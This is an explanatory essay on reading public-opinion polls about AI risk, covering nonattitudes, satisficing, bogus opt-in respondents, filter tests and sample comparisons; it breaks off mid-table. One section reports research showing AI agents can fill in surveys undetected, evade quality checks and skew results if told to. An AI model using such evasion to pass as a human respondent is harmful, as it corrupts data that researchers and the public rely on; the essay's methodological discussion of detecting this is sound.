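# Low knowledge, nonattitudes and how to read public answers about AI risk

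## What an answer to a poll question can be

An opinion poll asks a sample of people the same questions and reports what share of them chose each answer. Pollsters have asked about artificial intelligence for more than a decade, and far more often since chatbots became widely used at the end of 2022. Many of their questions are about everyday matters such as jobs. Others are about whether AI could wipe out humanity, or about regulating frontier labs. These are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The headline figures on extinction and regulation are large. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

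Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have doubted the usual reading of such a figure, which is that 86% of the public already held this view and the poll recorded it. They have not agreed on another reading. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that after almost a century of study, researchers still disagree about how to think of an attitude.

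Suppose a pollster asks a woman whether she is concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity, and she says yes. The pollster then asks whether she supports a bill that would make frontier labs let outside experts test their most advanced models before release, and she says yes again. (The bill is invented, but it resembles real ones.) The poll records the same two answers whatever her reasons. Her first yes may be a judgment she reached after reading about the risk, but it may also come from a general unease about AI, a scene in a film, or politeness. Her second could rest on knowledge of the bill, but it could equally rest on a dislike of technology companies, on having heard that her party is in favour, or on the fact that testing sounds like a good thing.

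A nonattitude is a survey answer from someone who had no opinion on the matter before being asked. Satisficing is giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out an accurate one. Cue-taking is adopting the position of a trusted party, leader or group without examining the issue. These can overlap, since someone with no opinion on a bill may adopt their party's position on the spot. Cue-taking is also hard to detect from poll totals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals may have followed leaders who began to warn about AI, or they may have watched the same events as conservatives and drawn a different conclusion.

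Two further terms describe the answers of a whole group. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people and not random error:

reliability = variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + variance of random error)

If half of the variation in answers on a ten-point scale of concern is noise, the scale's reliability is 0.5. Constraint is how well a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to related ones. If people who fear extinction were no more likely than anyone else to support the testing bill, there would be no constraint between the two answers.

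### Who is in the sample

Online pollsters recruit people in two main ways. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for rewards. For a probability-based panel, the pollster recruits people by random sampling, usually from postal addresses, and surveys them repeatedly. Random sampling gives every address a known chance of an invitation, so pollsters can use statistical theory to calculate the likely gap between sample and population. For a simple random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* say yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people who split evenly.

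Nobody knows the chance that a given person joins an opt-in panel, so the pollster weights the answers until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. This assumes that, within each group, people who sign up for surveys think like people who don't. The assumption is especially shaky for AI, because people who take online surveys for money probably know more about AI tools than people who don't. Rewards also attract some people who answer without reading the questions. Pollsters have to weight answers from probability-based panels too, because many people refuse the invitation to join.

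Good sampling does not show whether people who answer yes hold an opinion on the question. If nobody in a population had an opinion, a perfect random sample would still give a precise estimate of how that population answers.

### Three accounts of the survey response

The oldest of the three accounts is Philip Converse's, from 1964. Converse, a political scientist, saw that people often changed sides when interviewers asked them the same question again, and concluded that large parts of the public had no opinion to report. As Zaller and Feldman summarise the idea in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), such people politely indulge the interviewer by choosing one of the options almost at random. In its strict form, the account divides respondents on any issue into a group with fixed opinions and a group that in effect tosses a coin. Converse meant the strict form only for very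 abstract issues, and later wrote of opinions that are more or less "crystallized". Zaller and Feldman complain, fairly, that nobody has said how to measure crystallization apart from the stability it is supposed to explain. A bill about testing frontier models is remote from daily life and full of unfamiliar words, so the strict form ought to hold there if it holds anywhere.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, put the blame on the questions. Most people do have opinions in Achen's model, and each answer is the sum of a lasting opinion and an error that is new on every occasion:

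answer at time *t* = opinion + error at time *t*

The error comes from vague wording and response categories. Someone whose opinion never changes can still answer "somewhat support" one day and "somewhat oppose" the next, because the question doesn't define the boundary between them. Achen estimated the size of this error, applied the estimate to Converse's study, and traced nearly all of the inconsistency to it. According to a footnote in the paper, Converse had to revise the questions before putting them to members of Congress because the simplistic wording made them so hard to answer.

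Zaller and Feldman reject the assumption, shared by Converse and Achen, that a person who has an opinion on an issue has just one. Their model starts from considerations, which are any reasons, images or feelings that come to mind and push a person toward one answer, such as the thought of Pentagon waste during a question on defence spending. The model has three axioms: most people hold opposing considerations on most issues; people answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment; and chance partly decides which ones are salient, although recent thoughts are somewhat more likely to be.

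Zaller's book of the same year, *The nature and origins of mass opinion*, adds an account of where considerations come from. A person first receives a message, usually something that a politician, expert or commentator has said in the media. People who pay more attention receive more messages. The person then accepts or rejects the message depending on how well it fits their political values, though someone who knows little may accept a message that clashes with those values because they don't notice the clash. Accepted messages become considerations, and when a pollster calls, the person samples from these and averages what comes to mind. On this view, Ruth had no position on the bill until she heard the question, but she based her answer on things she really thinks. In a later essay, Zaller conceded that the model explains attitudes that follow political elites and overlooks others that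 are harder to shape.

### The same respondent on two days

Many people have mixed considerations about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it may take jobs. In a January 2023 survey, 46% of US respondents, the largest group, expected AI to do equal amounts of harm and good, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank.

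Suppose Ruth is one of them. Her brother lost a job to software, and she does not trust the people who run technology companies. But her father is ill, she has read that AI speeds up drug research, and she thinks government bungles anything to do with computers. When a pollster first asked her about the testing bill, she supported it. Three weeks later, another pollster asked her the same question and she opposed it.

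For Converse, Ruth's two answers are as random as coin tosses. Her feelings about her brother and her father are real, but she never formed an opinion on this bill from them, and nobody can predict her answer in a third interview.

Achen would say that Ruth mildly favoured testing on both days but pictured a quick check the first time and a year's delay the second, because the pollsters never said how long the tests would take. If they had, she would probably have given the same answer twice.

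In Zaller and Feldman's account, she understood the question well enough in both interviews but drew on different considerations in each. Her brother had called on the morning of the first, and she had just come back from the hospital before the second. She may have felt quite sure of her answer both times.

Zaller and Feldman's data include an example similar to that last version. In May 1987, a teacher told interviewers emphatically that the government should spend more, because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools.

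Ruth's two answers fit all three accounts equally well. To choose between them one has to look at what each implies about other evidence.

| Account | What knowledge does | How stable answers are | What new information does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converse | Separates people with real opinions from people who guess | Fixed for some people, random for the rest | Gives some people a first opinion; hardly moves those who already have one |
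| Achen | Little, since everyone faces the same vague question | Scattered around a fixed opinion; clearer questions reduce the scatter | Steadies answers if it clarifies the question; seldom moves the opinion itself |
| Zaller and Feldman | Supplies more considerations, and so steadier answers | Scattered around a lasting lean | Moves answers toward whatever it brings to mind, most of all among people with mixed considerations |

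Counting how many people repeat their answer does not distinguish the accounts. Suppose, following the strict form of Converse's account, that 40% of respondents have fixed opinions and 60% toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers repeat their answer by chance, so 70% of the sample gives the same answer twice. In Zaller and Feldman's illustration, 80% of a person's considerations point one way, and the person answers from one consideration drawn at random. The chance that this person gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With two interviews, a population of such people is hard to distinguish from Converse's, even though everyone in it has a leaning.

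The same arithmetic shows why knowledge should matter in Zaller and Feldman's account. If three considerations come to mind instead of one and the majority decides, the person answers in line with the underlying lean about 90% of the time and repeats the answer with a probability of about 0.81. Achen found only slight differences between groups of people in how well they understood the questions, which would mean that respondents are not the source of the random variation in answers. But Zaller and Feldman point to two later analyses that measured political awareness with tests of factual information. In both, better-informed people answered with less random variation, so question wording cannot explain all of it.

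The evidence against the strict form of Converse's account comes from asking people what was on their minds. In the 1987 survey, interviewers asked 457 people in May and 360 in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half of the respondents had to say what came to mind about the key phrases before they answered, and about three quarters of them showed some internal conflict over the two interviews. The other half explained their thoughts after answering, and between 36% and 48% of them showed conflict, depending on the issue. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early draft of the work, Zaller and Feldman (1987) add that even the least informed respondents generally made one or two remarks of substance, which one would not expect from people with blank minds.

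This evidence calls for caution because people tend to produce thoughts when an interviewer asks for them, and Zaller and Feldman admit in the draft that it is hard to tell how much respondents cared about the points they raised. The questions also concerned old domestic disputes that nearly every adult had met before, so the answers don't show that people have considerations about a bill they have never heard of.

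Context effects are harder to explain if people answer as though tossing a coin, because a coin toss doesn't depend on the previous question. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Among the other half of the sample, who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% were willing. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments in which question order moved answers by 19 points on average among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also called it very important, but did not move other people's answers at all. Being able to shift someone's answer therefore doesn't show that the person is indifferent.

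One of the model's predictions failed. If more considerations make answers steadier, people who have to stop and think before answering should be more consistent a month later. They were not, and among the less informed, those who stopped to think were less consistent than those who did not. On job guarantees, the correlation between the less informed respondents' May and June answers was 0.45 with stopping to think and 0.68 without it. The comparison is imperfect because interviewers let only the group that did not stop to think say that the issue did not interest them, and many of the least informed did so. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a poll on AI would yield truer opinions if respondents simply reflected for a minute.

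### Answering with little effort

Guessing also cannot by itself produce a lopsided majority in an AI poll, because it pulls results toward an even split. If some respondents toss a fair coin, half of them land on each side. The 86% who supported independent safety standards leave 14% for all other answers, so at most 28% of that sample could have been tossing coins. For the 73% who were concerned about human survival, the maximum is 54%. Lazy answering can still produce a lopsided result, because people who make little effort tend to err in the same direction.

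Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, divides careful answering into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and picks the option that fits. Krosnick calls this optimizing. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the memory search and the judgment, and uses the question's wording to find an answer that will seem acceptable.

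Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, as the respondent's ability falls and as motivation drops. The task is harder when the wording is obscure, the relevant facts take work to recall, the interviewer moves quickly or the room is distracting. Ability depends on general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic and whether the respondent already has a judgment on it. Motivation depends on how much the topic matters to the person, whether they believe the survey will have useful consequences and how tired they are. A question about a frontier-lab bill near the end of a long online survey encourages satisficing in all three ways. A question about whether AI could end humanity is at least easy to understand, so the same respondent may think carefully about it but satisfice on the bill.

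The resulting answers follow recognisable patterns. People who read a list of options tend to choose an early one that seems good enough, while people who hear the list more often choose a late one. They also tend to agree with statements and to choose the midpoint of a scale, the status quo or "don't know". When they rate a series of items, they give every item the same rating, for example marking "very concerned" for all ten AI risks on a list. In the extreme case, Krosnick's satisficers pick at random, as Converse's coin-tossers do.

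Yea-saying, or agreeing whatever the question, deserves the most suspicion in polls on AI regulation, where pollsters often describe a precaution and ask whether people support it. Krosnick reports that across ten studies an average of 52% agreed with a statement while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%. Subtracting an effect of that size would still leave a majority if 86% had agreed, but not if 54% had. The effect might well be larger for a bill nobody has heard of, since yea-saying is more common when a question is difficult.

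Yea-saying also persists. A person's tendency to agree correlates at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, and at 0.67 after four months. So a respondent with no opinion on the testing bill may say yes in March and again in July, and appear to have a settled view. Converse's rule of thumb, that changing answers reveal a lack of opinion, fails for such a person.

Krosnick's evidence is mixed. People who regard a topic as unimportant, or who have little confidence in their opinions on it, are no more prone to yea-saying than others, though under the theory they should be. The evidence that limited cognitive skill and fatigue cause yea-saying is much stronger.

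### No opinion on the bill, no opinion on AI

Satisficing concerns how much effort people put into answering, and it is compatible with any of the three accounts. Someone with a firm opinion may be too tired to consult it, while someone without one may think carefully about the question and, as Krosnick notes, form a reasonable new judgment from related beliefs. The second case is probably common in polls on AI legislation, and it is the one people most often misdescribe.

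Zaller and Feldman claimed that most citizens lack ready-made attitudes "at the level of specificity demanded in surveys", not that they lack views. Converse's claim also concerned one issue at a time, and allowed that somebody might care a great deal about one controversy and have no opinion on the next. Ruth can therefore have opinions about AI without having one on a particular AI bill. The Brookings review by Dreksler and colleagues reports that 82% of US voters in July 2023 agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry, and that 63% of the US public in 2023 thought government regulators lacked an adequate understanding of emerging technologies. A person who holds both views can draw on them when a pollster describes a testing bill, but the first is a reason to support the bill and the second is a reason to oppose it.

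Ruth's yes to the bill is by definition a nonattitude, since she had no opinion on the bill before the pollster asked. But it is also decent evidence that she wants someone other than the companies to check what they build. If she would say yes whether the testers worked for a federal agency or a private auditor, and whether the bill covered five companies or five hundred, then she was answering a question about oversight in general. A legislator could cite her answer as support for having some such law, but not for any clause in it.

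People can also make the opposite mistake. A critic who learns that few people have heard of a bill may conclude that the public has no views on AI worth consulting, but the critic has learned only that people do not follow legislation. And someone with a detailed opinion about AI at work, formed over years of using it, may never have considered whether it could end humanity.

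## Did a genuine person answer?

Converse, Achen, and Zaller and Feldman disagree about what goes on in Ruth's mind, but all assume that she read the question and tried to answer it. Some people on opt-in panels do neither. These "bogus respondents" make no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward.

Bogus respondents are mainly a problem for opt-in polls, where a cheat can open several accounts and take surveys all day. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* from May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who then ran survey methods at the US polling organisation, gives the example of someone with five automated accounts. If each account completed 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, that person could make $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own probability-based panel have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive about $11 for each, so a cheat could make about $22 a month.

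### Three ways to remove them

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three filters on an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults that Pew ran in November 2024. CloudResearch, a company that finds respondents for researchers, supplied the sample from an online marketplace for survey panels. Mercer let everyone finish the survey and then worked out which respondents each filter would have removed.

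The first filter was a set of trap questions, whose true answer is "no" for practically everyone. Respondents saw a list of social media platforms that included Fizzypress, which does not exist, and 6% said they used it. In answer to other questions, 9% claimed to have received money in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, an agency that closed in 1920, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a type of which only two were ever built. Mercer flagged anyone who said yes to at least one of the four, which came to 1,963 people, or 18% of the sample. (Pollsters also ask about invented companies and laws to find out how often sincere people give opinions on them, but Mercer only wanted to catch people who were not answering honestly.)

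The second was Sentry, CloudResearch's automated prescreening system. It asks a few questions before the survey starts, checks whether typed answers make sense, and looks for technical signs of fraud, such as two respondents sharing an internet address. Nearly half of the sample, 5,369 people, failed at least one check. Most of them had typed a poor answer to an open-ended question.

For the third, Mercer borrowed a method from political campaigns. Pew asked respondents for their name and address and looked them up in a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters in the country. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and Pew matched 73% of those. That left 3,977 people, or 36% of the sample.

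Nobody knows which of the 11,114 people were bogus, so Mercer compared the filters on three symptoms. One was saying yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. Another was giving a senseless answer, such as "Pizza", when asked what politicians should know about their situation. The third was an order effect. Attentive people should choose the same answer whichever way the list is ordered, so Mercer measured how many percentage points an answer gained when it moved from the bottom of the list to the top, averaged over 13 questions.

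| Filter | Sample removed | Yes to 10 or more of 15 | Senseless text answers | Average order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter-file match | 64% | 12% | about 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions and prescreening worked about equally well. Both filters remove people for saying yes too readily, so part of the drop in yea-saying is automatic. Order effects are a fairer test, and each filter cut them by roughly half. Prescreening removed almost three times as many people as the trap questions without doing clearly better, so it probably removed many honest respondents.

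Matching to the voter file made yea-saying and order effects worse. It removed everyone who refused to give their name and address, most of whom were presumably just protecting their privacy. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Among people whom Pew matched to a voter, the share was still 12%. Some bogus respondents had evidently given details that fitted a real voter, though perhaps not their own. Among supposed 18- to 29-year-olds, the share of yea-sayers rose from 10% to 25% after matching.

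Removing bogus respondents can also make a poll less accurate. Before filtering, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 presidential election, which matched Harris's real share and was 2 points below Trump's. After filtering, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, depending on the filter. The genuine respondents leaned further toward Harris than the country did, and the bogus ones had offset this by claiming to have voted for Trump. Those who said yes to 10 or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, the same kind of respondent favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suspects that many of them name whoever won.

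### How far bogus answers move a percentage

Let *b* be the bogus share of the sample, *p* the share of genuine respondents who say yes, and *q* the share of bogus respondents who say yes. Then:

observed share = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*

Suppose *b* is 7%, the share of Pew's unfiltered sample who said yes to 10 or more questions, and such people say yes 90% of the time. If 2% of genuine respondents hold some view, the poll will show 0.93 × 2% + 0.07 × 90%, or about 8%, four times the true figure. If 60% of them hold it, the poll will show about 62%.

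The error is the observed share minus *p*, or *b*(*q* − *p*). It cannot exceed *b*, and it shrinks as the true figure, *p*, approaches *q*, the rate at which bogus respondents say yes. The table applies the formula to four true figures, keeping *q* at 90%.

| Genuine respondents who say yes | Poll result if 7% are bogus | Poll result if 20% are bogus |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 34% |
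| 60% | 62% | 66% |
| 86% | 86% | 87% |

A bogus share of 20% would be high for a whole sample but is realistic for some groups within it. In February 2022, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a particular class of nuclear submarine. The true figure rounds to zero in every group, but according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12% of those under 30 said they were, as did 24% of those who called themselves Hispanic and 2% of everyone else.

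Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, probably because researchers are short of such people and cheats expect to qualify for more surveys that way. Pollsters also often ask about Hispanic origin with a yes/no question, so people who say yes to everything end up in the Hispanic group. These false answers can make young and Hispanic Americans seem worse at taking surveys than other Americans, although they are not.

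This second mechanism can produce a very large error by itself. About 19% of Americans are Hispanic. In a sample of 1,000 with 70 bogus respondents who say yes 90% of the time, 63 of the 70 will say they are Hispanic, alongside about 177 of the 930 genuine respondents. Bogus respondents then make up 26% of those who say they are Hispanic, although they are only 7% of the sample. If 90% of those 63 also claim a submarine licence, the poll will show that 24% of Hispanics have one. This matches Pew's result partly by luck, since the 7% comes from a later survey.

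A December 2023 poll had a similar problem with age. It found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, a result the news media covered widely. A month later, Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question in the same words, and 3% of people under 30 agreed. Assuming again that bogus respondents agree 90% of the time, they would have to make up about a fifth of the first poll's supposed young adults to explain the whole difference. That share is plausible, because when Pew compared three opt-in samples in 2023, 15% of their supposed 18- to 29-year-olds said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions.

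The best-known results on AI are fairly safe from this kind of error because they are large majorities of all adults. Suppose that 7% of the respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had been bogus and said yes 90% of the time. Genuine support for independent safety standards would still have been about 86%, and genuine concern about human survival would have been 72% instead of 73%. If the bogus share had been 18%, the share that failed Pew's trap questions, the figures would have been 85% and 69%. A narrow majority is less secure. If 18% of respondents were bogus and said yes at the same 90% rate, a reported 54% would mean that only 46% of genuine respondents had said yes.

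Bogus respondents are most likely to distort results about rare views and about young adults, and especially about rare views among young adults. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of genuine respondents of every age would be content for AI to replace humanity, and that 90% of bogus respondents say they would be. If 20% of the supposed under-30s are bogus but only 2% of older respondents are, the poll will show 26% agreement among the young and 12% among everyone else. Journalists would then report a generation gap that does not exist. The same problem affects results about any small group identified by a yes/no question, such as people who say they have fallen in love with a chatbot.

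Bogus answers cause only part of the error in opt-in samples. Pew Research Center's 2023 study *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* checked three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels against official figures on 28 subjects. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who receive food stamps by 16 points, as one would expect from yea-saying. But they understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points, which yea-saying would have raised. People who sign up for surveys are probably less likely to have a job, and trap questions can't correct for that because these respondents are answering truthfully.

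### AI systems as respondents

The formula assumes that bogus respondents say yes too often, but a good AI system need not do so. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that an AI agent could give survey answers indistinguishable from a human's and evade the usual quality checks. If such agents answered in the same proportions as people, *q* would equal *p* and the overall percentages would not change. If someone instructed them to favour one side, they could shift a result by as much as their share of the sample.

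*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents' ability to pass quality checks does not show that they have contaminated real panels. It distinguishes a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a panel without human help. Westwood demonstrated the second. To do the third, an agent would also need an account with a believable history and would have to keep that account while the panel company compared its behaviour across many surveys.

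Their logic is sound, but part of the reassurance depends on security systems that outsiders cannot inspect. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026, and they then posted it themselves. Tests on respondents in real panels provide better evidence. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2026 study in which people the researchers had verified as human failed AI-detection tests about 2% of the time, compared with 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, an older platform with weaker controls. Subtracting the 2% rate for verified humans leaves about 4% on Prolific, close to the 4.4% that Westwood and a co-author found there. Some of those who failed may be people who pasted in a chatbot's answer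 to one question. Even if all of them were agents, they could shift a percentage on Prolific by only about 4 points, though on Mechanical Turk they could reverse a large majority.

Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, maintains that most bad data comes from humans. Litman's team showed pictures to Mechanical Turk workers who had a record of poor answers in surveys meant for Americans, and 96% of the workers used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that people were behind accounts that had looked automated. But the team did this work between 2018 and 2023, and AI agents have become far more capable since. The findings are therefore a better guide to where bad data came from in those years than to where it comes from at the end of 2026.

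### A British survey that its sponsor withdrew

In 2024, YouGov surveyed people for Bible Society, a Christian charity, and found that 12% went to church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018. The increase seemed concentrated among the young. Bible Society published the results as *The Quiet Revival*, which attracted much press attention, and withdrew the report in March 2026.

YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* gives the pollster's explanation. When journalists first took an interest, the research team rechecked the data and found nothing wrong. A later analysis with newer tools found a higher rate of fraudulent respondents in the groups the survey had emphasised than was typical of polls at the time. YouGov had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures "in the optimal way". The survey's design also made it unusually vulnerable, because YouGov had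 set targets for the number of young people from each ethnic group, and cheats often claim to belong to such groups.

YouGov puts the effect on the main result at "a few points" and says it cannot work out the full effect, because it cannot apply all of its newer checks to old data. A few points would be enough to turn a true 8% into 12%, which would happen if 5% of the sample were bogus and 90% of those claimed to attend church. The survey had around 13,000 respondents, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, so the usual formula for a random sample would have given a margin of error of about 0.6 points. But a larger sample only reduces random error, and does not lower the share of bogus respondents.

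The sponsor, Bible Society, gives a harsher account. Its chief executive, Williams (2026), wrote in *Bible Society withdraws its “Quiet Revival” report* that YouGov had "failed to activate key quality control technologies" and had repeatedly assured the society over 15 months that the method was sound. YouGov confirms that its client asked about the method and could not see the fraud-detection systems. Other researchers had even less access. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) reports that David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, complained that the society had declined for a year to let other researchers study the data.

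Williams is right that YouGov's error does not prove all of the findings wrong, but a faulty survey is not evidence for them, and better evidence points against them. Pew Research Center reports that in the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random sampling, 8% of people aged 18 to 34 were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6% were in 2024. Williams also cites random-sample surveys in which young adults were more likely than older people to attend a place of worship, but these compare age groups at one time, so they do not show that attendance has risen.

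The case is a warning about trends in particular. If a pollster's checks that respondents are genuine work less well in the second of two surveys, a rare answer will seem to have become more common. A poll showing that belief in conscious AI had risen from 8% to 12% would need the same scrutiny as one showing a rise in churchgoing.

### The same AI questions put to two samples

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) made this comparison directly for AI in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. At the end of 2024, they gave the same questionnaire about the minds, moral standing and dangers of AI to 1,099 US adults recruited through Ipsos, a large polling company, and 1,510 recruited through Prolific. The two samples gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items. With samples this large, a difference of about 4 percentage points is enough to count as significant, so the 82%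 doesn't measure how large the differences were.

Some differences between the Ipsos and Prolific samples were large. Of the people with an opinion, 66% of the Ipsos sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings or experiences. In the Ipsos sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11% in the Prolific sample. Prolific respondents also saw AI as less of a threat. The data came from the same month, so advocates and opponents of regulation could each cite the figure that suited them.

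The sample that Pauketat and colleagues call "Ipsos" came from several sources, including Ipsos's own iSay panel and two other companies, Dynata and Disqo. People sign up for these panels, just as they do for Prolific. (Ipsos also runs a panel that it recruits by random sampling, so its name on a poll doesn't show how people were recruited.) The researchers describe the sample as nationally representative. They matched it to the census on education and income as well as age, sex, region and ethnicity, which makes it more like the country in those respects. But no official figure exists for support for a ban, so the matching can't show whether 66% or 57% is nearer the truth.

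The comparison also doesn't show that either sample contained fraud. The contamination formula gives a rough estimate of how much fraud could explain. If 7% of the Ipsos sample had been bogus and had said yes 90% of the time, the measured share who believe in sentient AI would have risen from a true 11% to about 17%, which matches the actual difference. The same bogus share would have raised support for the ban only from 57% to 59%. More than a quarter of the Ipsos sample would have had to be bogus to raise it to 66%.

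The two samples also differed in experience with AI, education and politics, but these differences do not explain the disagreement well. On Prolific, 64% had talked with an AI or a robot, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample, and only 16% had none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 48%. Prolific respondents were also better educated and more liberal. Pauketat and colleagues used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard technique that estimates how much of a gap between two groups would disappear if they had the same mix of people. The traits they measured explained 8% of the gap in caution about sentient AI and 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. On perceived threat, the traits predicted that Prolific respondents would be more worried than the Ipsos sample, but they were less worried. Weighting a Prolific sample to match the country on age, politics and use of AI would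 therefore probably not reproduce the Ipsos figures.

### Reading a methods statement

The most useful thing to know about a poll is how the pollster found the respondents, and vague phrases can hide this. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk to fellow pollsters, describes a company that said it recruited "by invitation" when the invitation was an advertisement on social media. "Nationally representative" often means only that the sample matches the census on a few traits. In a good statement of methods, the pollster either describes random selection from a list of addresses or phone numbers or says plainly that people volunteered.

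For an opt-in poll, the statement should also name the panels. Some polling companies use only their own panels, while others buy respondents from marketplaces that list hundreds. The supplier itself may be dishonest. US prosecutors have charged eight people over an alleged scheme in which leaders of two linked survey companies had recruits pose as genuine survey-takers and sold $10 million of fraudulent data. Langer also warns about routers, programs that assign people to surveys based on their answers to earlier questions. If a router sends everyone who uses chatbots to a study of chatbots, a poll on AI risk running at the same time will include too few of them, and readers won't be able to tell from the results.

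The number of people a pollster removed is informative if the statement also gives the reasons. A sales representative told Langer that quality checks typically remove 3% of one panel's respondents, whereas Langer has seen 15% or more elsewhere. A low figure may mean that the panel has few bogus respondents or that the checks are weak. Trap questions are a good sign. Mercer notes that checks for people who finish too quickly or always pick the first option miss most bogus respondents, so those checks are not enough. The pollster should also have varied the order of the answers, because bogus respondents favour the top of the list.

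Many opt-in polls report a margin of sampling error, but the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, regards the usual margin as misleading for opt-in samples. It is more useful to check how many people are in any subgroup that makes the headline, the exact wording of the question, and whether the pollster will give outside researchers the individual answers. Researchers can use those answers to check whether the young adults who want AI to replace humanity also claim to use Fizzypress.

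## How much people know about AI systems, companies and laws

Once a pollster has removed the bogus respondents, those left are people like Ruth, who read the question and answered it honestly. They may still know very little about its subject. Pollsters measure knowledge by asking people whether they have heard of something, asking them to rate their own understanding, or setting questions that have right and wrong answers. These measures can give very different results even when the same people answer about the same thing.

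People can know a fact about AI without knowing the term for it, as with "hallucinations", the false statements that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults about them in October 2025. In the survey, 47% had heard people say that AI can hallucinate, and 40% said they knew what this meant. Yet 74% agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, so at least a third of the sample agreed without claiming to know the term.

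Asking whether people have heard of something is quick, but someone can say yes after seeing a name once in a headline. Self-ratings depend on how much people think there is to know and whether they recognise the jargon, so they can be too low as well as too high. Factual questions come closest to measuring knowledge, but people can get them right by guessing or, when a statement is true, by tending to agree. In the hallucination survey, an average of 70% answered correctly on two true statements and 56% on three false ones. A tendency to agree would produce a gap like that, but the false statements may also have been harder.

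### AI and the companies that build it

Almost every American has now heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share who had heard or read "a lot" about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in February 2026. The share who had heard at least a little rose from 85% to 96%. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so that year's figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but nearly all of the rise came before then. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found that nearly half of Americans had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI by August 2025, up from just over a third a year earlier.

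Respondents decide for themselves what counts as "a lot" and don't have to say what they heard. If Ruth had heard many stories about AI in drug research and jobs lost to AI, she could truthfully say she has heard a lot about AI, even if she couldn't name a frontier lab.

In March 2026, YouGov showed 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which ones they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that at least 92% had heard of each of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only 1.8% said they had heard of a company that the researchers had invented, so few people were ticking boxes at random. Recognition of the AI companies was lower and much more uneven. The last three columns of the table give gaps in percentage points.

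| Company | Had heard of it | Postgraduates minus people with high school or less | Men minus women | Democrats minus Republicans |
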